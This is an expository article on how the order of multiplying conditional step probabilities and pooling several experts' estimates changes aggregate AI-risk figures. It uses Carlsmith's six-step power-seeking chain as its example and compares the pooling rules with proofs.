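# Multiplying Then Pooling, or Pooling Then Multiplying, Conditional Estimates of AI Risk

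## What are the two orders, and how can they give different answers?

Researchers usually estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways. Some make a direct estimate, using overall judgement to give a single probability for the whole event. Others split the path to the catastrophe into steps that must all happen for it to occur, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities.

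With one expert, the step-by-step method gives one product. With several experts, an analyst also has to combine their answers into a group figure. The analyst can either multiply each expert's steps together and then average the products, or average the experts' answers to each step and then multiply the averages. For some kinds of average, the two orders can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more, and which result is higher depends on the kind of average.

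### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Multiplying steps relies on conditional probability. P(B given A) means the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. Suppose a factory manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the local port closes next month. If the port closes, the manager gives the factory a 50% chance of running out of parts; if the port stays open, 2%. The probability that the port closes and the factory runs out is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. In symbols:

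P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor has to be the conditional probability, here the manager's 50% probability of running out of parts if the port closes. The overall probability of running out, whether or not the port closes, is about 16% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02). Multiplying 30% by that 16% gives about 5%, a third of the correct 15%.

For three events, one treats "A and B" as a single event and applies the same rule again:

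P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. The events don't have to be independent, because the conditional probabilities account for any dependence between them. Since no factor can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step. If an expert puts one step at 1%, their total is at most 1%, whatever they answer for the other steps.

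### A chain of six steps

Much of the later discussion took up a chain written by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it was that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He divided the path to this outcome into six steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

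| Step | What has to happen, if the earlier steps have happened | Carlsmith's figure, April 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
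| Alignment difficulty | Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage or something comparable | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
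| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The later figures can look surprisingly high for such drastic events because they assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Carlsmith put high-impact failures at 65% because, if the incentives are strong and safe systems are much harder to build, people are probably already making dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. He did not go higher mainly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first, because the systems might have limited abilities or short horizons, and because companies and governments have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He saw a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human control. He still gave disempowerment 40%, since a world that has suffered such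 damage from misbehaving AI is already in serious trouble. Somebody who estimated the chance of disempowerment without assuming the earlier steps would have reason to give a much lower number.

An appendix to the same work shows how a step's probability depends on its place in the chain. When Carlsmith rewrote the argument with fewer steps, leaving out the one about incentives, his figure for alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 35%. He explained that without strong incentives to build the systems at all, it would be harder for a dangerous system to count as attractive to deploy.

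He was unsure of the 5%. When he used low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also considered the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six steps did not. For instance, developers might build and release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

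The table shows Carlsmith's estimates as of April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to above 10%, without new figures for the individual steps. In November 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by AI companies like Anthropic destroys the entire future of the human species. His estimate has clearly risen since 2021, although the 2025 figure does not measure quite the same thing as the earlier product, because it is a direct estimate with no 2070 deadline and no list of steps.

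### Four pooling rules

Reviewers of Carlsmith's work gave their own probabilities for his steps, and their totals lay several orders of magnitude apart. Anyone who wants one figure from such a group needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns several experts' probabilities for one event into one probability. Suppose three experts give an event 10%, 20% and 90%. Four simple rules give four different answers:

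- The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average: (10% + 20% + 90%) / 3 = 40%.
- The median is the middle answer when the answers stand in order of size: 20%. With an even number of experts it is the midpoint of the two middle answers.
- The geometric mean of probabilities is the nth root of the product of n probabilities: the cube root of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 is about 0.26, or 26%.
- The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of n experts' odds, turned back into a probability: the cube root of 1/9 × 1/4 × 9 is about 0.63, and 0.63 / 1.63 is about 39%.

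The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 1/9, and 90% gives odds of 9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

The rules differ most in how they treat an expert who is nearly certain. The table shows the effect of changing either the highest of the three experts' estimates from 90% to 99% or the lowest from 10% to 1%.

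| The three answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 90% | 40% | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 10%, 20%, 99% | 43% | 20% | 27% | 58% |
| 1%, 20%, 90% | 37% | 20% | 12% | 22% |

Moving the high expert from 90% to 99%, or the low expert from 10% to 1%, shifts the arithmetic mean by three percentage points and leaves the median unchanged. The geometric mean of probabilities falls by more than half when the low expert goes lower, but barely changes when the high expert goes higher. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot in both cases, because the high expert's odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, and the low expert's fall elevenfold, from 1/9 to 1/99.

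On a yes-or-no question, the geometric mean of probabilities, unlike the other three rules, can give chances for the event happening and not happening that don't add up to 100%. It gave 26% for the event happening, but applied to the probabilities that the event does not happen (90%, 80% and 10%), it gives 42%, for a total of only 68%. The answer therefore depends on whether the question is about disaster or survival. The geometric mean of odds gives 39% and 61%, which add up to 100%.

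### Rows first or columns first

Picture the experts' answers as a grid with one row for each expert and one column for each step. To multiply first is to work along the rows: multiply each expert's own step probabilities, which leaves one product per expert, and then pool those products. To pool first is to work down the columns: pool all the experts' answers to the first step, then all their answers to the second, and so on, and then multiply the pooled steps. For two experts and two steps, with a₁ and a₂ as one expert's answers and b₁ and b₂ as the other's, the arithmetic mean gives:

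Multiply first: (a₁ × a₂ + b₁ × b₂) / 2

Pool first: (a₁ + b₁) / 2 × (a₂ + b₂) / 2

The two orders give the same answer if the two experts agree on either step, but different answers if they disagree on both. Suppose one expert answers 20% at both steps and the other answers 80% at both. Multiplying first gives products of 4% and 64%, which have a mean of 34%. Pooling first gives 50% at each step, and a product of 25%.

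The two orders also need different data. Multiplying first requires each expert's answer for every step, while pooling first requires only the average for each step, which is often all that a survey summary contains. A reader who multiplies the published averages has pooled first, perhaps without realizing there was another option.

### Two experts who disagree at every step

In an example from an online discussion of AI risk, the gap between the orders is very large. Aida gives 10% at each of six steps, and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's product is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, and Bjorn's is 0.99 to the sixth power, about 94%. The original example gave two group figures, 47% and 0.4%, both from pooling the finished products. The other figures here are calculated from the same answers.

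With the arithmetic mean, multiplying first gives a group figure of 47%, the average of one in a million and 94%. Aida's figure is so small that it adds almost nothing to the sum, so the group figure is about half of Bjorn's. Pooling first gives an average of 54.5% at each step, and 0.545 to the sixth power is 2.6%.

Multiplying first gives Aida overall odds of about one to a million and Bjorn overall odds of about 16 to 1. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is odds of 0.004, or a probability of 0.4%. Pooling first combines their odds at each step, which are 1/9 for Aida and 99 for Bjorn. The product is 11 and its square root is 3.32, which gives a pooled probability of 76.8% for each step. Multiplying that probability across the six steps gives 20.6%.

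The geometric mean of probabilities gives the same answer in either order. If we multiply first, the answer is the square root of 0.000001 × 0.941, or about 0.1%. If we pool first, the estimate for each step is the square root of 0.1 × 0.99, or about 31.5%, and multiplying the six steps together also gives about 0.1%.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
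| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 20.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The median needs no separate row because, with two experts, it equals the arithmetic mean. With more experts, the two can differ, and the median can also depend on the order. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. Multiplying first gives products of 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median is 9%. Pooling first gives a median of 50% at each step, so the product is 25%.

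Aida and Bjorn are further apart than most pairs of experts, and they disagree in the same direction at all six steps. Milder disagreement produces a smaller gap. If one expert gave 40% at every step and the other 60%, the arithmetic mean would be 2.5% multiplying first and 1.6% pooling first. The geometric mean of odds would give 1.4% and 1.6%. Few people would care about differences this small in a risk estimate. But as in the table, pooling first lowers the arithmetic-mean figure and raises the figure from the geometric mean of odds.

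Which order gives the more pessimistic figure depends on the pooling rule, so a reader who knows only the order can't tell which way a published figure leans. With the same twelve answers from Aida and Bjorn, switching from multiplying first to pooling first divides the arithmetic-mean figure by 18 but multiplies the odds figure by about 50. This reversal is harder to explain than the size of the gap. It has to do with how each rule weighs probabilities close to 0 or 1, and with Bjorn being more extreme at every step while Aida is far more extreme over the whole chain.

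## Which pooling rules give the same answer in either order?

Of the four pooling rules, only the geometric mean of probabilities always gives the same result whether you multiply first or pool first. The arithmetic mean and the median do so for some sets of answers. The geometric mean of odds almost never does. Unless somebody answers exactly 0% or 100%, it gives the same result only if the experts agree on every step.

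The table shows three cases, each with two experts and two steps. In each of the last three columns, the multiply-first figure comes before the pool-first figure.

| First expert's two steps | Second expert's two steps | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 34%, 25% | 16%, 16% | 21%, 25% |
| 20% and 80% | 80% and 20% | 16%, 25% | 16%, 16% | 16%, 25% |
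| 10% and 50% | 90% and 50% | 25%, 25% | 15%, 15% | 17%, 25% |

In the second row, both experts put the whole chain at 16%, but pooling their estimates for each step before multiplying gives 25% with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds.

### Arithmetic mean: the gap is a covariance

Covariance measures whether experts who answer above average at one step also tend to answer above average at another. Each expert's deviation at a step is their answer minus the group mean. The covariance is the average, over all experts, of each expert's deviation at the first step multiplied by their deviation at the second.

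Call the two group means X and Y, and write one expert's answers as X + u and Y + v. That expert's product is

(X + u)(Y + v) = XY + Xv + Yu + uv

Now average over the experts. The two middle terms disappear, because distances from a mean average to zero. The average of uv is the covariance, and XY is the pool-first figure. So for two steps:

multiply first − pool first = covariance of the two steps

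In the first row of the table, the experts are 30 points below and 30 points above the mean at both steps. Each product of distances is 0.09, so the covariance is 0.09, which is the difference between 34% and 25%. In the second row the expert who is low on one step is high on the other, the covariance is −0.09, and multiplying first gives 16%. In the third row nobody is any distance from the mean at the second step, so the covariance is zero and the orders agree. (Spreadsheets and statistical packages often divide by the number of experts minus one when they compute a covariance. The identity needs division by the number of experts. With only two experts, the other version is twice as large.)

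A covariance that looks negligible in percentage points can still be a large fraction of a small risk. If one expert gives 1% at both steps and another gives 19% at both, pooling first gives 1% and multiplying first gives 1.81%, which is less than one point more but 81% higher. In the first row of the table, the gap is nine points, but the multiply-first figure is only 36% higher.

With more than two steps, the two orders agree if the experts disagree on only one of them, because every agreed step is a common factor that can be taken outside the average. If the experts disagree on two or more steps, and the same experts are high on each of those, multiplying first gives the higher figure for a chain of any length. This is because the covariance of two steps equals half the average, over all pairs of experts, of the pair's difference at one step times their difference at the other. When the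 experts rank the same way at both steps, no term in that average is negative. The experts' running products after two steps then rank the same way too, so the covariance between those products and the third step can't be negative either, and the same argument applies to each further step.

For n experts and m steps, the multiply-first figure is at most n^(m−1) times the pool-first figure. Adding up the experts' answers at each step and multiplying the sums gives every expert's own product plus cross terms that can't be negative, so the result is at least as large as the sum of the products. Dividing to turn the sums into averages gives the limit. For two experts and six steps the maximum ratio is 32, and Aida and Bjorn's answers gave 18. There is no limit on how many times larger the pool-first figure can be, because each expert might give 0% to a different step, which makes every product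 zero but leaves the pooled steps above zero.

For chains of three or more steps, the two orders can give different answers even when every pair of steps has zero covariance. Suppose four experts give the estimates (10%, 10%, 10%), (90%, 90%, 10%), (90%, 10%, 90%) and (10%, 90%, 90%) for three steps. Every pair of steps has zero covariance. The four products are 0.1%, 8.1%, 8.1% and 8.1%, with a mean of 6.1%, but pooling first gives 50% for each step and a product of 12.5%. No expert gives 90% for all three steps, which can't be seen from the pairwise covariances.

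Because of the covariance, averaging can make the two steps look related even when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose both experts in the first row think so. Averaging their opinions gives 50% for the first step, 50% for the second and 34% for both, but independent events with those probabilities would have a joint probability of 25%. Pivato, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* (2008), reports a proof by Lehrer and Wagner that a weighted arithmetic mean always preserves independence only if it gives one expert all the weight. He lists this among the rule's deficiencies. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), ask why a group should preserve a judgement of independence that is accidental and reflects no insight into what causes what. On their view the covariance isn't a fault in itself, though it is harder to defend where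 the experts have causal reasons for thinking the steps independent.

### Geometric mean of probabilities: the one rule that commutes

This rule commutes because the factors of a product can go in any order. If two experts give x₁ and x₂ at the first step and y₁ and y₂ at the second, then

√(x₁y₁ × x₂y₂) = √(x₁x₂) × √(y₁y₂)

The left side multiplies first and the right side pools first. In the first row of the table, the left side is the square root of 0.04 × 0.64 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.4. Both equal 16%. The same rearrangement works for any number of experts and steps.

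The geometric mean also gives the same answer in either order when some experts count for more than others. The weighted version raises each expert's estimate to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results, with weights that sum to one. However, each expert's weight must be the same at every step. An analyst who wants to trust an economist more about incentives and an engineer more about alignment can do so by pooling first, but in general no single set of weights applied to each expert's final product will reproduce the result.

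No other kind of rule commutes, given two mild conditions: unanimity (if all experts give the same answer, the rule returns it) and continuity (a tiny change in an answer makes only a tiny change in the result). The proof below covers two experts with answers above zero, and more experts add nothing new. Let f be the pooling rule, used both for single steps and for whole chains. To commute, it has to satisfy

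f(x₁y₁, x₂y₂) = f(x₁, x₂) × f(y₁, y₂)

Start by separating the experts. The pair of answers (x₁, x₂) is the pair (x₁, 1) multiplied by the pair (1, x₂), so f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, 1) × f(1, x₂). The pooled figure is therefore one function of the first expert's answer times another function of the second's. Call the first function g, so that g(x) = f(x, 1). Applying the commuting condition to (x, 1) and (y, 1) gives

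g(xy) = g(x) × g(y)

This is the multiplicative Cauchy equation. Let c = g(1/2). Then g(1/4) = c², g(1/8) = c³, and g(√(1/2)) = √c. In the same way, c determines g at every fractional power of 1/2, and continuity determines g between them. The pooled figure is a probability, so c can't exceed 1. It can't be 0 either, because g would then be 0 at every root of 1/2. Those roots get arbitrarily close to 1, so continuity would make g(1) = 0, but unanimity requires g(1) = 1. So c = (1/2)^w for some w ≥ 0. Since every probability above zero is also a power of 1/2, g(x) = x^w for all of them.

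The second expert's function has the same form with its own exponent, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂. When both experts answer x, unanimity requires the pooled answer to be x as well, so x^(w₁ + w₂) = x and the exponents sum to one. The rule is therefore a weighted geometric mean, or the ordinary geometric mean if it treats the experts alike.

### What commuting costs

The drawback is that the pooled chances of an event happening and not happening can sum to less than 100%, as the earlier example with three experts showed. In the first row of the table, pooling the experts' totals gives a 16% chance of catastrophe and a 59% chance of avoiding it, so somebody who pools the chances of avoiding it and subtracts the result from 100% will report a risk of 41% rather than 16%.

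The shortfall comes from a general inequality. Write G for the geometric mean of a list with one number for each expert. For two lists a and b of non-negative numbers, added expert by expert,

G(a) + G(b) ≤ G(a + b)

Vîjîitu (2026) proves this for weighted and unweighted geometric means in *Cauchy–Schwarz' inequality and beyond*. When all the numbers are positive, the proof is short. For each expert, a and b each make up a share of a + b, and the two shares sum to one. The arithmetic means of the two lists of shares therefore also sum to one. A geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean of the same list, so the geometric means of the shares sum to at most one. Multiplying by G(a + b) gives G(a) + G(b) ≤ G(a + b). If a holds the experts' probabilities that an event happens and b their probabilities that it doesn't, every entry of a + b is 1, so the pooled "yes" and "no" can't sum to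 more than 1.

The pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to exactly 1 only in special cases. According to Cook (2022), the two sides of *Mahler's inequality* are equal only if the lists are proportional or both have a zero in the same position. No expert can give 0% to both an event and its opposite, so the lists must be proportional. This means that every expert has the same ratio of "yes" to "no", and therefore the same probability. With unequal weights, experts whose weight is zero drop out, so a rule that gives one expert all the weight also produces a sum of 1.

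Together, these two results show that a rule that commutes has to be a weighted geometric mean, and that a weighted geometric mean is guaranteed to give chances of "yes" and "no" that sum to one only if it copies a single expert. Norman Dalkey proved a similar theorem in a 1972 paper for the RAND Corporation. As Pivato states it, a rule that applies one function to the experts' conditional probabilities, whatever the events are, has to be a dictatorship, meaning that it repeats one expert's opinion. In *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, written at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the statistician Lee Abramson points out that averages add correctly over events that exclude each other but don't multiply correctly for independent events that both happen, while geometric means multiply correctly but don't add correctly.

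Requirements about adding probabilities single out the arithmetic mean, just as requirements about multiplying them single out the geometric mean. Dietrich and List present a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that applies to questions with more than two possible outcomes. If the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, the rule keeps any probabilities on which all the experts agree, and the results are proper probabilities, then the rule must be a weighted arithmetic mean.

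*On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* argues that Dalkey's theorem rests on an unreasonable assumption, that the group's figure depends only on the experts' numbers and never on which event they are judging. Without that assumption, an analyst working with a risk chain could take the geometric mean of the answers about catastrophe and define the chance of survival as whatever remains. Both orders would agree, and the two chances would sum to 100%. But the analyst's only basis for using 16% rather than 41% would be the choice of which question gets the geometric mean.

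The same problem arises when a catastrophe can happen by either of two mutually exclusive routes. Suppose one expert gives the routes 10% and 40%, and another gives them 40% and 10%, so both put the total at 50%. The geometric mean is 20% for each route, which adds up to only 40%. Splitting a catastrophe into exclusive routes can therefore lower the pooled estimate even when every expert agrees on the total.

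Dalkey concluded that consistency shouldn't be the only test of a pooling rule. He proposed the Emerson Principle, named after Ralph Waldo Emerson's line about foolish consistency. As Abramson describes it, a rule's accuracy matters at least as much as its consistency, so one should score rules against actual outcomes. That is sensible advice for weather or elections, but it is hard to apply to Carlsmith's full chain because nobody will be able to score the last steps in time for the result to be useful.

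### Geometric mean of odds: rescaling breaks the agreement

One way to restore the missing probability is to rescale, dividing the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for "yes" and the geometric mean of their probabilities for "no" by the sum of the two means. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, define geometric pooling this way for yes-or-no questions and note that it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. For answers of 30% and 80%, they get 57%; without rescaling, the result would be 49%. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, also includes the rescaling in his definition of geometric pooling.

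In much of the literature, "geometric pooling" refers to the rescaled rule, which does not commute with multiplication. People often mistakenly assume that it does because they have learned that geometric means commute with multiplication. The rescaled rule does not, because the odds of a joint event are not the product of the odds of its steps. For example, two steps of 50% each have odds of 1, and the product of those odds is 1, but the chance of both is 25%, which is odds of 1/3.

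The mistake is understandable, because the geometric mean of odds does commute with some other operations. If new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, the group figure is the same whether the update comes before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Pettigrew considers the case where people give probabilities for an event and its opposite that don't sum to one, and an analyst can correct them before or after pooling. With geometric pooling the order makes no difference, provided that the correction multiplies both of a person's numbers by the same factor. In a chain of steps, by contrast, each expert multiplies probabilities rather than odds, and uses different numbers from the other experts.

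The size of the gap has an exact formula. For each step k, let pₖ be the list of the experts' answers, and let

sₖ = G(pₖ) + G(1 − pₖ)

This is the sum of the pooled "yes" and "no" probabilities before rescaling. It equals 1 when the experts agree and falls as they disagree more. Let P be the list of the experts' products for the whole chain, and let S = G(P) + G(1 − P) be the same sum for the products.

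Pooling first gives G(pₖ)/sₖ at each step. Multiplying these across m steps gives the product of all the G(pₖ), which equals G(P) because G commutes, divided by s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ. Multiplying first gives G(P)/S. As long as no expert gives 0% to any step, G(P) cancels from the ratio:

pool first / multiply first = S / (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ)

This ratio is never below 1. For two steps with answers x and y, multiply out the denominator, using the fact that a product of geometric means is the geometric mean of the products:

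s₁ × s₂ = G(xy) + G(x(1 − y)) + G((1 − x)y) + G((1 − x)(1 − y))

The first term is G(P). For every expert, the quantities inside the last three terms sum to 1 − xy, the expert's probability that the chain fails somewhere. By the inequality for sums, the last three terms add up to at most G(1 − P), so s₁ × s₂ is at most S. The same argument applies to m steps, where the expansion has 2^m terms, one of them is G(P), and the quantities inside the others sum to 1 − P for every expert. So with the geometric mean of odds, pooling first never gives a lower figure than multiplying first.

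For answers strictly between 0% and 100%, the two orders give the same result only if all the experts agree at every step. For the results to match, the quantities inside those last three terms must be proportional across the experts. The ratio of the second quantity, (1 − x)y, to the third, (1 − x)(1 − y), is the odds of y, so every expert must give the same odds at the second step. Likewise, the ratio of x(1 − y) to (1 − x)(1 − y) is the odds of x, so they must also give the same odds at the first step. The same argument applies to longer chains.

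Disagreement at a single step is therefore enough to make the two orders give different answers, as the third row of the table shows. The experts give 90% and 10% at the first step and both give 50% at the second. Pooling first gives odds of 1, or 50%, at the first step, and multiplying by the second step's 50% gives 25%. Multiplying first gives totals of 45% and 5%, whose pooled odds are about 0.208, or 17.2%. In the formula, s₁ is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, s₂ is 1, and S is 0.15 + 0.723 = 0.873. Dividing 0.873 by 0.6 gives 1.45, which matches 25% divided by 17.2%. With the arithmetic mean, both orders give 25% in this case.

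Since S can't exceed 1, the formula also limits the size of the gap. If two experts answer 35% and 65% at a step, sₖ is about 0.954. If they split like that at all six steps of a chain, the pool-first figure is at most a third higher than the multiply-first figure. If they split 20% to 80% at every step, sₖ is 0.8 and the pool-first figure is at most 3.8 times the multiply-first figure. An analyst can calculate this limit from the answers to each step, without knowing which answers came from the same person.

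The same fact means that the multiply-first figure always lies between G(P), the plain geometric mean of the experts' products, and the pool-first figure. The multiply-first figure is G(P)/S, so it can't be lower than G(P). In the first row of the table, the geometric mean is 16%, the multiply-first figure is 21% and the pool-first figure is 25%.

### Median: either order can be higher

The median's problem closely resembles what legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. In Pivato's version, three jurors vote on a claim A, on the claim that A implies B, and on B. One juror accepts all three. Another accepts A but rejects the implication, and so rejects B. The third rejects A, accepts the implication and rejects B. A and the implication each have majority support, but a majority rejects B.

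If the experts give probabilities instead of votes, the median can also depend on whether we multiply or pool first. Suppose one expert gives 90% for both steps, a second gives 90% and then 10%, and a third gives 10% and then 90%. Their products are 81%, 9% and 9%, so multiplying first gives a median of 9%. Pooling first gives a median of 90% at each step, and a product of 81%. If the first expert instead gives 10% for both steps, and the other two answer as before, the products are 1%, 9% and 9%. Multiplying first still gives 9%, but pooling first gives 10% at each step and a product of 1%. Pooling first therefore gives an answer nine times higher in the first example and nine times lower in the second.

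The median does give the same answer in either order if the experts disagree on only one step, because multiplying every answer by the same number multiplies the middle answer by that number. It also does so if the number of experts is odd and they rank the same way at every step, because the same expert is then always in the middle and that expert's product is the middle product. If the number of experts is even and they rank the same way at every step, the median is the average of the two middle experts' estimates. The gap between the two methods is then the same as if we took the arithmetic mean of those two experts alone, and multiplying first gives a result at least as high as pooling first.

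## Can pooling each expert's whole distribution remove the conflict?

Pooling each expert's whole distribution removes the conflict for the arithmetic mean, because the conditional probabilities taken from the pooled distribution multiply to the same figure as multiplying first and then pooling. The conflict remains for the geometric mean of odds. The logarithmic pool, which extends that rule to more than two outcomes, gives a third figure between the results of the two orders.

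A chain of six steps has seven possible outcomes. It can stop at any of the six steps, or all six can happen and end in catastrophe. An expert's six answers determine the probability they give each outcome. Aida, who gave 10% at every step, gives the chain a 90% chance of stopping at the first step and a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of stopping at the second. Bjorn, who gave 99% at every step, gives these two outcomes 1% and 0.99%. An analyst can pool the two experts' probabilities for each outcome, then use the results to calculate the group's probability for any step.

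| Outcome | Aida | Bjorn | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at step 1 | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Stops at step 2 | 9% | 0.99% | 5.0% | 21.4% |
| Stops at step 3 | 0.9% | 0.98% | 0.94% | 6.7% |
| Stops at step 4 | 0.09% | 0.97% | 0.53% | 2.1% |
| Stops at step 5 | 0.009% | 0.96% | 0.48% | 0.67% |
| Stops at step 6 | 0.0009% | 0.95% | 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Catastrophe | 0.0001% | 94.1% | 47.1% | 0.70% |

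### The linear pool changes the weights at every step

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome. To find its figure for step k, divide the pooled probability that the first k steps all happen by the pooled probability that the first k − 1 all happen. Let wᵢ be expert i's weight, with weights that sum to one. Let pᵢₖ be that expert's answer at step k, and rᵢₖ the product of the expert's answers to all the steps before k, with rᵢ₁ = 1. Then, adding over the experts,

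pooled step k = Σ wᵢ rᵢₖ pᵢₖ / Σ wᵢ rᵢₖ

This is a weighted average of the answers to step k. The formula multiplies each expert's starting weight by the probability that the expert gave to all the earlier steps, then rescales the weights to sum to one. When the analyst multiplies the pooled steps together, the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next, leaving the weighted mean of the experts' products, which is the multiply-first figure.

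| Step | Aida's weight | Bjorn's weight | Pooled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.010% | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.0% |

The product of the last column is 47%. Pooling first with fixed weights gave 54.5% at every step and a product of 2.6%.

The weights follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the analyst thinks Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to have the right picture. Bjorn gave step 1 a 99% chance and Aida gave it 10%, so if it happens, Aida's weight falls from 50% to 9.2%. After five such steps have happened, Aida's weight is about one in 95,000. Fixed weights ignore this evidence and still give Aida's estimate for step 6 half the weight.

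The updating treats each expert's answers as a single set, so it doesn't account for an expert who is wrong about when powerful AI arrives but right about how hard it is to align. An analyst who thinks the experts' errors at different steps are unrelated has a reason to keep the weights fixed.

### Marginalization

The linear pool also gives the same result whether the analyst merges outcomes before or after averaging. Adding up the six ways of stopping to get each expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe and then averaging gives 53%, and so does averaging all seven outcomes and then adding those six. The statistician Kevin McConway called this property marginalization. As Dietrich and List report, he proved in 1981 that a rule has it exactly when the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. This is the main condition of the earlier theorem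 that singles out the weighted arithmetic mean for questions with more than two outcomes, such as a six-step chain, which has seven.

The weights in that theorem must be the same for every event. If an economist gets more weight on some events and an engineer on others, the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive events may no longer add up correctly. The shifting weights in the table do not break this requirement, because they apply to conditional probabilities, while the weights on the seven outcomes stay at 50% each.

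Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, regard marginalization as a fault. In their example, Mr. X asks two political science professors he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. To find out whether to take them seriously, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and is sure that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 90% and is sure that he is an extraterrestrial. Someone who saw only the answers about residence might sensibly weight the professors equally, but someone who saw all the answers would ignore the second professor. A rule with marginalization and fixed weights can't use the extra information. Kyburg and Pittarelli do allow, in an aside, that people who believe in extraterrestrials may reliably keep track of the celebrities they suspect of being extraterrestrials.

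The same objection applies to chains. Bayes' rule lowers an expert's weight only when events go against that expert's forecasts. If an expert's answer to one step shows that they misread the question, the analyst has to lower that expert's starting weight by hand.

### The logarithmic pool and external Bayesianity

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then divides these means by their sum. With two outcomes, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Its main attraction is external Bayesianity, which means that, as with odds, the group reaches the same distribution whether it updates on shared evidence before or after pooling.

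Suppose the experts agree on the likelihood L of a piece of evidence under each outcome. Each expert updates by multiplying the probability of each outcome by L and rescaling. Pooling before or after the update gives the same result, because the geometric mean of L × a and L × b is L times the geometric mean of a and b. This also holds for unequal weights that sum to one, since the powers of L still multiply to L. When the evidence only rules outcomes out, L is 0 or 1, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that the order then makes no difference even if the weights don't sum to one.

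*Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) repeats a warning from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that if a group's pooling rule isn't externally Bayesian, members can try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before the result of an experiment is known. An externally Bayesian group also doesn't need to meet again after new data come in.

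*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, by Genest, McConway and Schervish, derives the general form of externally Bayesian rules under certain technical conditions. As Faria and Smith state the result, the possibilities must be divisible into at least four parts of non-zero size, and the pooled probability of an outcome must depend, apart from rescaling, only on which outcome it is and on the experts' probabilities for it. The rule is then a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to one, possibly with a fixed extra factor for each outcome. Genest's earlier paper, *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, singled out the plain logarithmic pool under stricter regularity conditions. External Bayesianity and respect for unanimity do not by themselves guarantee a logarithmic pool with fixed weights because, as Dietrich and List point out, a geometric rule whose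 weights shift systematically with the experts' opinions can satisfy both.

They also say the case for external Bayesianity holds only for information the experts share. Suppose several experts start with a low probability for an event, and separate evidence raises each expert's probability to 90%. The combined evidence supports a figure above 90%, but the logarithmic pool still gives 90%. For private evidence, they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities for each outcome instead of averaging them.

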